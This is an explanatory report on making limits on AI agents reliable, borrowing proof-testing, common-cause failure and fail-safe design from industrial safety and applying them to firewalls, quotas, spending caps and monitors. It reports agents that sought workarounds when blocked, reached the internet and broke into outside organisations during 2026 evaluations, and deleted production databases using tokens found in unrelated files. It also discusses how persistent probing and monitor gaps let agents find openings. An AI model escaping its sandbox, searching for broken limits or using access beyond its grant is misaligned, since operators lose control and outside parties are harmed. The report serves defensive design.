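The formula slightly overestimates the risk when tests are rare, because it doesn't account for the fact that a broken limit cannot break again. Lundteigen and Rausand's exact version gives 0.21 for yearly tests. The difference is negligible for monthly and daily tests.

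Nearly all of these tests will find nothing. A daily test of the planner's limit would find it broken about once in 730 days, and a manager who sees two years of clean results may decide to stop testing. Without the tests, the next break could last until an agent exceeded the limit.

The formula also assumes that a broken limit is repaired as soon as a test finds the fault. If the agent keeps working during the repair, this increases the PFD by *λ* times the repair time. A one-week repair adds almost 0.01, so moving from monthly to daily tests would reduce the PFD only from 0.03 to 0.01. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that this increase disappears if the plant stops during the repair. Pausing the agent until the limit is repaired has the same effect.

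Unlike a valve, which corrodes, a firewall rule doesn't wear out. A faulty rule is usually wrong from the start or becomes wrong when somebody changes something. If it was wrong on its first day, the limit has been broken for the whole time before the first test, not half of it. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* makes the related point that the IEC measure mainly suits hardware, and that a fixed chance of failure per demand is a more natural model for software.

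Operators should therefore test a limit before its first use and after every change. They should also test at regular intervals, because some changes happen without their knowledge. A colleague may move a project to another billing account and lose its spending cap, or a stranger may register a domain name that an exercise relied on being unregistered.

### Tests that miss part of the limit

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, shows that frequent tests have limited benefit if they cover only part of a system. In the example, a valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year, and engineers can test it fully only when the plant shuts down every four years. With full tests alone, its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which can detect slightly more than half of the failures, lowers this to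 0.015. Even hourly partial tests could not lower it below 0.014, because the remaining failures still go undetected for up to four years.

The planner's employer could make the same mistake with a network limit. Suppose half the breaks affect the sandbox's own firewall rule and half affect a database server on which the agent can run commands. If the employer tests the sandbox daily but the server once a year, the average PFD is about 0.125, so some path to the internet is open for about 46 days a year. Testing the server every month would help far more than testing the sandbox every hour. In one of the 2026 incidents, the agent got online through the machines it was supposed to attack, so a test from its own container might well have found nothing wrong.

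Some tests miss failures for practical reasons, according to HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*. Engineers cannot test a canister of explosion-suppressing powder without using it up, and cannot test some other components while the plant is running. Testing an agent's permissions poses a similar problem, because the most direct way to check whether it can delete the live database is to have it try, which could destroy the data.

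### How to test a limit safely

Operators can routinely test limits with the same harmless requests that would measure a failure rate, such as an attempt to contact an outside server that the company owns. They should try this from every machine the agent can use, not only the sandbox. They should check the server's log as well as the error message, because a request can reach the server even when the reply doesn't come back.

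To test a permission, the operator can use the agent's own credentials to try to delete an empty dummy database. The dummy has to be under the same policies as the live database. If an explicit denial names only the live database, the test will delete the dummy even though the limit works. The test will also mislead the operator if the denial names only the dummy, because it will pass while the live database is unprotected.

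Triggering a small cap on a spare project shows that the provider's mechanism works, but not that the live project still has a cap. A daily script can check the live project by comparing its cap's amount and status with the operator's record of the intended cap. This would detect, for example, a Google cap that a colleague had lifted for the rest of the month. If a quota test starts an extra machine that the quota should have blocked, the operator should delete that machine immediately.

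Each test also needs to send a request to a permitted address, which should succeed. If the sandbox has lost its network connection altogether, it can't reach the forbidden address, so the test passes even if the block isn't working. The request to the permitted address would also fail, revealing the problem. The operator also needs an alert for tests that didn't run, because a test script, like a limit, can stop working without anyone noticing.

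Tests should not change the limit's settings. An engineer who opens a firewall to check whether a second safeguard catches the traffic may forget to close it again. Such experiments are safer on a copy of the set-up, as long as the operator also tests the live version in ways that don't change it.

### Two layers are not twice as good, or fifty times

A second layer is another safeguard that can prevent the same harm. If two layers are each broken 2 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both are broken at once 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 per cent of the time, one-fiftieth as often as a single layer.

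But layers often fail together. Engineers call this common-cause failure, meaning that one fault disables several safeguards at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the most widely used way to calculate its effect, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction *β* of each layer's failures disables all layers at once and that the rest are independent. If each layer is broken a share *p* of the time, both are broken for about

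[(1 − *β*) × *p*]² + *β* × *p*.

If *p* is 2 per cent and *β* is a tenth, the result is 0.23 per cent, almost six times the figure for independent layers.

| Share of failures in common | Both layers broken | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04% | 4 |
| 5% | 0.14% | 12 |
| 10% | 0.23% | 20 |
| 20% | 0.43% | 37 |
| 50% | 1.0% | 88 |

Shared faults account for 0.20 of the 0.23 per cent, so a third layer of the same kind would reduce the total only to about 0.20 per cent. Halving the share of failures that are common to both layers would reduce it to 0.14 per cent. In this model, an operator with two layers gains more by making them more independent than by adding a third.

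IEC 61508's 37-question checklist for estimating *β* gives values of up to 5 per cent for logic solvers and up to 10 per cent for sensors and final elements, according to Rausand and Lundteigen. These values may be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues' *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggests values of 11 to 20 per cent, depending on the equipment, compared with the 5 to 7 per cent previously assumed in the industry's data handbook. The installations differed greatly, and some had no shared failures for certain types of equipment.

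Nobody seems to have measured *β* for limits in the cloud. It is probably high for two firewall rules from the same template and much lower for a firewall and a spending cap from different companies. The oil and gas figures suggest that people who design several layers tend to overestimate how independent the layers are.

The timing of tests matters for layers too. If an operator tests both layers on the same day, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test, and Rausand and Lundteigen's formula for this case gives 0.24 per cent instead of 0.23. If the operator instead alternates between the layers, testing each as often as before, and immediately checks the other whenever one fails, a shared fault lasts half as long on average. The total then falls to about 0.13 per cent with almost no extra testing.

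An operator must also be able to tell which layer refused a test request. If the firewall and a gateway behind it both block an address, the firewall stops a request from the sandbox before it reaches the gateway. The test will keep passing even if the gateway is broken, and the operator will find out only when the firewall breaks as well.

### What cloud safeguards have in common

Rausand and Lundteigen list some causes of layers failing together, including shared software, staff, procedures and location. In cloud systems, a shared policy store is another cause. Google's regional copies of Service Control ran on separate machines, but in June 2025 they all read the same faulty policy and crashed. Templates have a similar effect, since every sandbox started from a template with an open network also has an open network.

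Someone with a single administrator account can undo several layers in one session by loosening the firewall, raising the quota and deleting the budget. Grigorev's automatic backups should have been a second layer of protection for the course platform's database, but the agent's Terraform command deleted both the database and the backups because the same set-up managed them.

A mistaken assumption is harder to find, since it doesn't appear in any list of components. The opening in Irregular's exercises went unnoticed from at least April to July 2026, and the incident from January suggests that part of it was older. Anthropic believed the network was closed and told the agent so in its prompt. The prompt added no independent safeguard because it relied on the same belief, so both were wrong at once. An automated monitor that Anthropic later tried on one of the transcripts largely accepted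 the agent's mistaken view that everything was simulated.

Involving several companies with separate security teams did not help either. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet and broke into outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

To make such failures less likely, HSE recommends using different technologies, independent utilities and test procedures, and physical separation. But Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid using different technologies because this adds complexity and can lead to maintenance mistakes. If the planner's employer replaced one of two identical firewalls with another maker's product, its engineers would have to learn two ways of writing rules. If this halved the share of common failures to 5 per cent but raised each firewall's failure probability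 from 2 to 3 per cent, both would still be broken 0.23 per cent of the time.

It is often better to combine limits that already work differently. A quota on processors and a cap on spending both restrict how much an agent can rent, but they count different things, usually in different programs. If a meter wrongly showed no spending, the quota would still apply.

### Facebook's faulty safeguard

On 4 October 2021, Facebook engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess the capacity of the company's backbone, the network that connects its data centres. The command accidentally cut every connection, causing an outage. Facebook (2021) explains in its post-mortem that an audit tool should have stopped the command but failed because of a bug. Facebook doesn't say in the post-mortem how long the bug had been there or whether anyone had tested the tool with a dangerous command. Communications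 of the ACM asked the company about the tool but got no further details.

Losing the backbone then disabled much of what the engineers needed for the repair. Facebook's smaller facilities run name servers, which translate web names into addresses. A facility that can't reach the data centres stops announcing its name servers to the internet, which is sensible if only its own connection is faulty. This time all the facilities lost contact and stopped announcing their name servers at once, so nobody could find Facebook's servers even though the name servers were still working.

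The failure of the name servers also broke many of Facebook's internal repair tools. Engineers lost both their usual access to the data centres and the separate emergency network. The company had to send people to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed them down.

Facebook had practised for large failures in "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The drills helped with the restart, when a sudden surge of traffic and power use could have caused new crashes. But no drill had simulated the loss of the entire backbone. As with HSE's partial valve test, repeating the drills more often would not have revealed the kind of failure they left out. Operators of agents could usefully rehearse stopping an agent when their usual login and control panel don't work.

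### Anthropic's changes of August 2026

After the incidents in Irregular's exercises, Anthropic concluded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In July, Anthropic had already named several measures that might have exposed the opening sooner, including checking every path to the internet before the tests began.

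Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of rules. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection must stay outside the sandbox. The organisation must verify this configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic also follows the rules internally and has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. OpenAI said in August that it would review its arrangements with outside testers, including isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test.

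The PFD formula gives a rough estimate of how much a check before every evaluation helps. Irregular usually completes its tests within three days. If a network limit breaks once every two years and a thorough check is done just before a three-day evaluation, the limit is broken for about 0.2 per cent of the evaluation on average, compared with 25 per cent under yearly tests. This assumes that the check covers every machine. A partner who shares the original misunderstanding about which machines should be closed could carry out the check faithfully and still miss the opening.

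Partners should also confirm that each exercise has a solution. Agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible, so this check reduces how often the network limit is needed, though it doesn't make the limit more reliable.

For its own evaluations, Anthropic has added a program that watches for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. The program blocks any such action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's comparable system alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. An agent can take many actions in half an hour. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 in its run, and at that pace it would have taken between 28 and 95 more before such a pause, depending on how long the run lasted.

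When Anthropic tried its new blocking monitors on the incidents, they caught the behaviour reliably. But Anthropic built them after studying these incidents, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. A filter that Anthropic had built to vet its coding agent's actions did less well. It would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's.

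Whether 7 per cent is enough depends on what happens after a denial. When the coding filter denies an action, the agent can try something else, though the filter prompts the user after three denials in a row. If the first denial ended the task, and each action had an independent 7 per cent chance of being denied, the agent would have a 97 per cent chance of being stopped within 50 actions.

Ending the task at the first alarm also stops harmless work, because monitors raise false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags one action in 1,000 will end 63 per cent of harmless runs that are 1,000 actions long. Anthropic does not use the coding filter in cybersecurity tests because it would raise too many alarms.

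### When the agent searches for openings

The industrial formulas assume that demands are rare. HSE limits the PFD formula to systems that face at most one demand a year and no more than two demands per test interval. As a rule of thumb, the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1, so that a test usually finds a fault before the next demand occurs. If an agent tries to cross a limit once an hour and the operator tests the limit once a day, the product is 24.

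The limit in the earlier example breaks once every two years and is tested daily. If it faces one demand a year, at a random time, the chance that it fails on that demand is 0.07 per cent. If an agent tries it every hour, the agent will almost always find a break before the next test, so it gets through about once every two years. That is roughly 700 times as often as with one demand a year, although the PFD is the same. Daily tests still help because they limit a break to about 12 hours on average, but they rarely stop the agent from using it. For systems that face frequent or continuous demands, HSE uses the number of failures per hour instead of the PFD.

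The same problem affects layers. If two layers are both broken at once for 0.23 per cent of the year, they leave an opening for about 20 hours. A once-a-year accident will almost certainly fall outside those hours, but an agent that works around the clock and keeps trying will find the opening.

An agent that meets one refusal may also search for a broken limit by trying another address, credential or machine, which an overflowing tank can't do. If 100 separate limits are each broken 0.07 per cent of the time, there is a 7 per cent chance that at least one is broken at any given moment. If each is broken 2 per cent of the time, the chance is 87 per cent.

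How much this matters depends on the agent's work. Anthropic notes that cybersecurity tests favour models that persistently probe their surroundings, and that developers run such tests many thousands of times. The planner's agent has little reason to try forbidden addresses while its files are available and its tools work. The formulas may therefore be roughly right for it on most days, but they become too optimistic when something blocks its task.

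An operator can detect this from refusals, because an agent usually collects several before it finds an opening. Suppose the planner's agent starts trying the 100 limits one after another, each broken 0.07 per cent of the time. If a program outside the sandbox pauses the agent after five attempts, its chance of finding an opening falls from 7 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. The right number of attempts depends on how often the agent is refused in normal work, which the operator can learn from the logs. The pause does not help if the first attempt succeeds, as it may when the whole network is open by mistake.

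## Which designs fail safe?

Testing and extra layers make a limit less likely to fail when an agent reaches it, but the limit's design determines how much harm a failure causes. Designers first have to choose what happens when a check returns no result, and cloud providers and operators of agents have good reasons to make different choices.

### Why cloud providers want checks to fail open

After the outage of June 2025, Google promised that its policy checks would fail open, and wrote in the incident report that Ventrata reproduces that its programs should handle errors correctly "and if need be fail open". This is the right choice for a provider's quotas, because nearly all the requests that reach a quota check are legitimate, and the provider can bill for any excess or deal with it later. Failing open for an hour lets a few customers use too much, which does less harm than failing closed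 and stopping every customer at once.

Some designers make the same choice for agents. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates, small programs that compare each tool call with a policy rule before it runs. If a gate crashes, the system records the error and lets the call through, so a bug in a gate does not block valid work. This makes sense when most calls are correct and people can undo the mistakes.

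Failing closed can also stop many agents at once. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system in which a language model evaluates every tool call. If that model is unavailable, the system refuses all tool calls from all agents until the model is back.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. Suppose the transport planner's agent is moving the timetable to a new database. It has taken the old database offline but not yet connected the new one when the permission check breaks and refuses every request. Passengers then have no timetable until a person finishes the job. If the agent keeps running, it may also look for a workaround, as agents did before both database deletions and several of the 2026 break-ins. When a limit fails closed, the operator should therefore stop the agent too.

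### Why a limit on an agent usually has to fail closed

An operator who lets an agent work unsupervised is relying on the limit instead of a person. If the limit fails open, nothing checks the agent's actions until someone notices the fault, which may be too late. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the production database within nine seconds of finding a token.

Agents can also cause the fault by sending too many requests. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests Oathpost, a program that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may run and records the decision before it answers. Each running copy of the program accepts at most 64 requests at once and turns away any more. The agent's software treats a turned-away request the same as a breakdown. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's agents could get about 58 decisions a second before answers became slow, so 60 agents each making one call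 a second would be slightly too many. If the limit failed open, some calls would then go unchecked when the agents were busiest.

Code that fails open can also disable other safeguards. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, studied 40 open-source agent systems. In 30 of them, they found 146 cases where a program should have rejected an invalid reply from a language model but used a default or carried on. In one case, an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the request to the model fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the check approves the call. Two later safeguards would refuse the call if the check reported an error, but it reports an ordinary approval instead.

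### Choosing by consequence

Neither rule suits every action, so a designer can choose action by action. For requests that arrive during a fault, let *q* be the share that a working check would have refused, *H* the average harm if one of those goes through, and *B* the average cost of blocking a legitimate one. Failing closed is better if

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *B*.

Suppose a working check would refuse 1 request in 1,000 (all the figures here are invented). If wrongly deleting a database costs $500,000 and delaying a legitimate deletion costs $100, failing open costs $500 per request on average and failing closed about $100. A wrong weather lookup might cost $1 and a blocked one $2, so the check on lookups should fail open. A request to shut down a machine that the agent started should also go through, because the machine would keep incurring charges if the request were blocked.

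Current products offer part of this choice. Oathpost lets operators set each role to "closed" or "open with alert". Under "open with alert", a call that gets no decision runs anyway once the agent's software has logged it to disk. Shaw caused database crashes and other breakdowns during a test of 17,810 calls, and no role set to "closed" ran a call without a recorded approval. Oathpost's documentation recommends "closed" for every role with an enforced policy, but the default is "open with alert". An operator who writes a strict policy but overlooks this setting therefore has a limit that fails open.

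A setting for each role is also coarse, since the planner's agent may both read and delete ticket files under the same role. Tracekit, another system Shaw discusses, has a setting for each class of tools.

For robots, *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes refusing all ordinary actions when a check fails but approving a few emergency actions in advance. The robot is still allowed to stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help. A separate policy lists these actions and the narrow conditions for each. The planner's employer could likewise let the agent reconnect the old timetable database, shut down machines it started and call for help while the main check is down. The conditions matter because an agent allowed to shut down any machine could stop a colleague's job.

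Choosing by consequence requires estimating the consequence. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) proposes charging each action for the loss that would remain after every attempt to undo it. The charge is small for a draft order that the buyer can cancel and large for a signed long-term contract. If the system doesn't recognise an action, it charges the highest rate that could apply.

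In Mohammadi's simulation, 50 purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and a price alert prompted them all to buy at once. With only per-agent limits, the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times the $250,000 it could tolerate. A shared budget kept exposure within that amount in all 300 runs but allowed only 14 per cent of the purchases in the rush. The result depends on how the system prices actions, and Mohammadi acknowledges that losses can exceed the budget if those prices are too low.

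### Deny by default

A system that denies by default refuses every request that no rule explicitly allows. Security engineers have recommended this since the 1960s because a forgotten rule stops work, so somebody notices. An allowlist is safer than a blocklist for the same reason.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for agents that refuses any tool its policy doesn't list and blocks every web address if its list of permitted addresses is empty.

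A quota that denies by default treats a blank maximum as zero. If the usage count is blank, the system should assume that the agent has used up its quota and refuse the request. Reading a blank count as zero would let the agent rent its whole quota again, as a meter stuck at zero does.

When Oathpost loses its usage counters, it makes the riskier choice of treating them as zero for every role except those that both enforce their policy and fail closed. It does record that it has not evaluated the rules that depend on those counters.

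Impossible values should count as blank too. Sikaroudi reports that an early version of Concordat accepted negative budgets. When one agent hands part of its budget to another, Concordat subtracts that amount from the first agent's budget, so an agent with $10 that handed over −$5 would have been left with $15.

Denying by default protects against missing settings but not wrong ones. A quota mistyped as 64,000 still takes effect, and so does an over-broad role, because both are set explicitly. The design can even encourage over-broad roles, because an engineer who has dealt with ten refusals in a morning may grant every permission to stop the refusals.

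### Reserve the highest possible cost

A limit can still work when the meter reports usage late, provided the limit doesn't depend on the meter. Before each model call, the enforcement point can calculate the most the call could cost. If the remaining budget is less than that, it refuses the call. Otherwise, it reserves that amount and returns any unspent part to the budget when the call ends.

Suppose the planner's agent has $1.00 left. Its next call sends 20,000 tokens at $5 per million and allows a reply of up to 8,000 tokens at $25 per million, so it can cost at most $0.10 + $0.20 = $0.30. The enforcement point reserves $0.30, which leaves $0.70 for any other call that starts in the meantime. The reply is only 2,000 tokens long, so the call costs $0.15. The enforcement point refunds the other $0.15, and the agent has $0.85.

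*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compared reservation with five existing ways of limiting an agent, which count its steps or check the cost after each call. When the agent was stuck in a loop with a cap of two cents, each of the five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while reservation never did. A four-line counter that used the same cost estimate did equally well in Khan's tests with a single agent, so operators don't need elaborate software for this.

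Reservations tie up money, and Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times the real cost. If 20 agents each reserve $0.50 for a call that costs $0.10, they reserve all of a $10 budget but spend only $2. Counting the tokens exactly brings the reservation close to the real cost but delays each call by about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds.

The method also fails if the calculated maximum is too low. Some models reason at length before they answer, and providers bill for this hidden reasoning even when it exceeds the maximum length set for the reply. For such models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's controls on reasoning and keeping the reservation as a second safeguard.

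Calls with an unknown outcome need special care. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a budget for two payments, one each for agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost. The system eventually assumes that A has failed and gives A's share to B, which makes a second payment. Then A's original payment goes through, so a budget for two payments has covered three.

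A payment that never happened looks the same from outside as one that is merely slow, so waiting longer before the refund doesn't solve this. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until the recipient's system confirms that the payment went through or never can. The system in *Agent libOS* (2026) charges an unclear operation at its maximum if it has no better measurement. Both methods can lock up unspent money, but that is safer than spending it twice.

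### Leases that expire

An enforcement point must contact the ledger, the central record of the budget, to reserve money. If the ledger is unreachable, the enforcement points could refuse all spending, or each could use the last balance it received. *Global Coherence* (2026) shows why the second option fails. If the budget is 10 and nothing has been spent, two agents can each get approval to spend 6, and together they spend 12.

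A lease is a compromise between the two. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes it as an agreement that lets someone use or control something until a set time. The paper proposed leases for shared files, so that a computer could use its own copy for perhaps ten seconds without checking with the server each time. A budget ledger can likewise lease a small sum to each agent's enforcement point for a short time.

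Suppose the planner's employer has a budget of $100 and four agents. The ledger leases $5 to each agent for ten minutes and immediately counts the $20 as spent. If the ledger then loses contact with all four agents, they can spend at most that $20, however long the fault lasts, and the total stays within $100. If each agent could instead spend up to the last known balance of $100, together they could spend $400. The leases also expire, so a forgotten agent can't spend the rest of its $5 a week later.

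When a lease expires without a report, the ledger has no record of how much the agent spent. It should keep counting the full $5 as spent until the enforcement point reports back. Otherwise, it could repeat the mistake with the three payments. This rule also makes clock errors less dangerous. Gray and Cheriton warn that a holder with a slow clock may continue to use an expired lease. As long as the ledger hasn't given the money to anyone else, a slow clock can let the agent spend for longer, but not more than $5 in total.

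Leases make a budget less flexible because an agent can't borrow another's unused share. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) describes a similar scheme for databases with copies in several places. Copies can transfer spending rights to each other while they are in contact, but a copy that is cut off can use only the rights it already holds.

In effect, a leased budget fails open up to the size of the lease and then fails closed. An agent that spends $272 an hour, as the DN42 agent did, uses up $5 in 66 seconds. To keep four such agents working through a 40-minute outage, their employer would have to give each a lease of about $181 and accept up to $725 of spending without contact.

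Some charges, such as those for a rented machine, keep building up after the agent's lease expires. The machine therefore needs its own lease, such as a timer that shuts it down unless the enforcement point renews it.

### Keep the last valid policy and change it in stages

In both the Google outage of June 2025 and the Cloudflare outage that November, a faulty file replaced one that worked. A program can avoid this by checking a new file before using it. If a field is blank or a value is impossible, the program keeps the previous file and alerts an engineer. Such a check might have kept both faults from affecting customers.

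Changing policies in stages catches some of the errors that this check misses. The operator applies the new policy in one region or to a few agents, waits, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. Google has promised to roll out its policy data this way. Until it could fix its system, it froze all changes to Service Control and all manual policy updates, according to the report in Ventrata.

A staged rollout catches a policy that is too strict much more reliably than one that is too loose. If the new policy wrongly blocks agents in the first region, their users complain. But if it raises the planner's quota from 64 processors to 64,000, the first region runs smoothly, so the operator continues the rollout. Each stage therefore needs a test request that the new policy should refuse.

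Keeping the old policy is risky when the new one was meant to remove a permission. If an engineer tries to remove the agent's permission to delete databases, but a typo makes the new policy invalid, the agent keeps the permission and the engineer may believe it is gone. A staged change also leaves the permission in force for longer in the regions that are updated later.

Operators therefore need a separate way to stop an agent immediately. According to Shaw, Oathpost has kill switches that an operator can use on a single agent or tool. A stored policy should also expire if the program can't fetch a newer one for a long time, because the operator may have revoked some of the permissions it grants since then.

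### Put the limit out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change its own limit may do so by accident, for example by deleting old files, including the record of its start time. Operators can prevent this by keeping the enforcement point, the policy and the counts on another machine, under an account that the agent can't use. The agent's role must not include permission to edit those settings either.

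The system in *aiAuthZ* keeps its policies, users' keys and the secrets for outside services on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials to read or change them. Anthropic applied part of this idea when it required its outside testers to keep the model's keys out of the sandbox.

If a gateway holds the only key to a service, the limit fails closed without any error-handling code, because the agent has no key to call the service with when the gateway crashes. In Gemini CLI, by contrast, tools can run without an answer from the model that checks them, so what happens when that check fails depends on how a programmer handled the error. *AuthGuard-R* recommends that every command to a robot's motors pass through the program that authorises its actions. Otherwise, the robot might carry out the language model's commands unchecked if that program crashes.

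This protection covers only requests that must pass through the gateway. Zhu and Wang assume in their proofs that the agent has no other credentials and no other path to the protected action. That assumption would not have held at PocketOS, where the agent found a working token in an unrelated file. The gateway also enforces its policy as written, so it does not narrow a role that is too broad.

### Remove the capability

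An agent can't misuse a capability it doesn't have. Weng and colleagues rank the constraints in agent systems by strength. An instruction in the prompt is the weakest kind, a check in the program code is stronger, and the strongest is to leave out the capability, for example by never offering the model a certain tool. Only about 8 per cent of the constraints they found in the 40 systems were of the strongest kind. Developers had used that kind in only a quarter of the cases where Weng and colleagues considered it necessary.

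A sandbox with no route to the internet stays closed even if somebody forgets a firewall rule. An operator can similarly limit permissions by giving the agent its own cloud account, with a copy of the ticket data and nothing else. If the agent can't reach credentials for any other account, it can't delete the live timetable, even if its role allows every operation in its own account. This is probably the best protection against an over-broad role, because nobody has to list all the dangerous operations in advance.

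A prepaid balance limits spending in a similar way. Khan describes a payment service called ATXP that rejects an agent's requests with the message "402 Payment Required" once the agent's wallet is empty. This limits the loss to roughly the wallet's balance, as long as automatic reloading is off. But the provider still has to meter usage to know when the balance has run out, and delays in metering left some Gemini users slightly in debt. A prepaid balance is therefore a firm limit only if the provider absorbs such debts.

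These bounds are too blunt for an agent that needs even one website. It needs a route, and once an engineer opens one, the operator depends on a firewall rule again. In a cloud network, having no route is also just a setting that a template or a colleague can change. Some of Irregular's exercises had internet access for months without anyone knowing, although they were supposed to have none.

### Pause without destroying anything

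An operator can also suspend the whole agent, which does the least harm if its files, machines and data stay intact until a person has looked at them. Google's spending caps come close to this. According to Nambi, when a cap triggers, Google deletes no data or resources and leaves other services running. A person can lift the block with one click. Fixed fees, such as those for reserved capacity, continue during the pause.

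If pausing a run does little harm, the operator can accept more false alarms. With one false alarm per 1,000 actions, a monitor that ends the run would stop most harmless 1,000-action runs, while one that pauses it for a ten-minute review would lengthen those runs by ten minutes on average. But reviewing 200 such runs a day would take about 33 hours, and people who approve that many harmless actions will probably stop reading them carefully.

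With Google's caps, lifting a pause can remove the limit. It would be safer if whoever lifts the pause had to enter a new maximum before the agent could continue.

A pause, like a refusal, can interrupt a task at a bad moment. The agent should finish or reverse the current step before pausing, unless that step is the problem. Otherwise the planner's timetable, for example, could stay offline until someone reviews the case.

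A pause also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. In one version of Mohammadi's simulation, a circuit breaker halted all purchases once losses reached the company's limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the loss figures arrived immediately, and at 2.2 times the limit when the figures arrived 50 time steps late.

### Seven designs against five faults

The table covers cases where the operator has set up each design correctly and one of the five faults then occurs elsewhere in the system. Several designs work well against a late meter or an unreachable checker, but far fewer help against an over-broad role or an open network route, the faults behind the deletion at PocketOS and the break-ins from Irregular's exercises. Removing the capability is the only design that limits the damage from both in advance, but it is often impractical because the agent needs the capability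 for its work.

| Design | Blank policy | Late meter | Unreachable checker | Over-broad role | Open network route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny by default | Refuses requests | No help | Refuses requests, if no answer counts as a refusal | No help | Closes routes that nobody has explicitly allowed |
| Reserve the highest cost | No help | Keeps spending within the budget | Stops new spending | No help | No help |
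| Leases that expire | No help | Keep spending within the leases | Allow spending up to the leases, then stop it | Shorten the access, if credentials expire too | No help |
| Last valid policy, staged changes | Keeps the old policy | No help | Works from the stored policy for a time | Helps only with a test at each stage | Helps only with a test at each stage |
| Limit out of the agent's reach | No help | No help | Refuses requests, if the gateway holds the only key | Stops the agent from widening the role | No help |
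| No route, separate account or prepaid balance | Limits the damage | Prepaid balance limits most of the loss | Still works, except that a prepaid balance needs its meter | Separate account confines the damage | No route leaves a missing firewall rule harmless |
| Pause that destroys nothing | No help | Stops spending, but late | Stops the agent, if lost contact triggers the pause | Acts only after the first damage | Acts only once a monitor detects the traffic |
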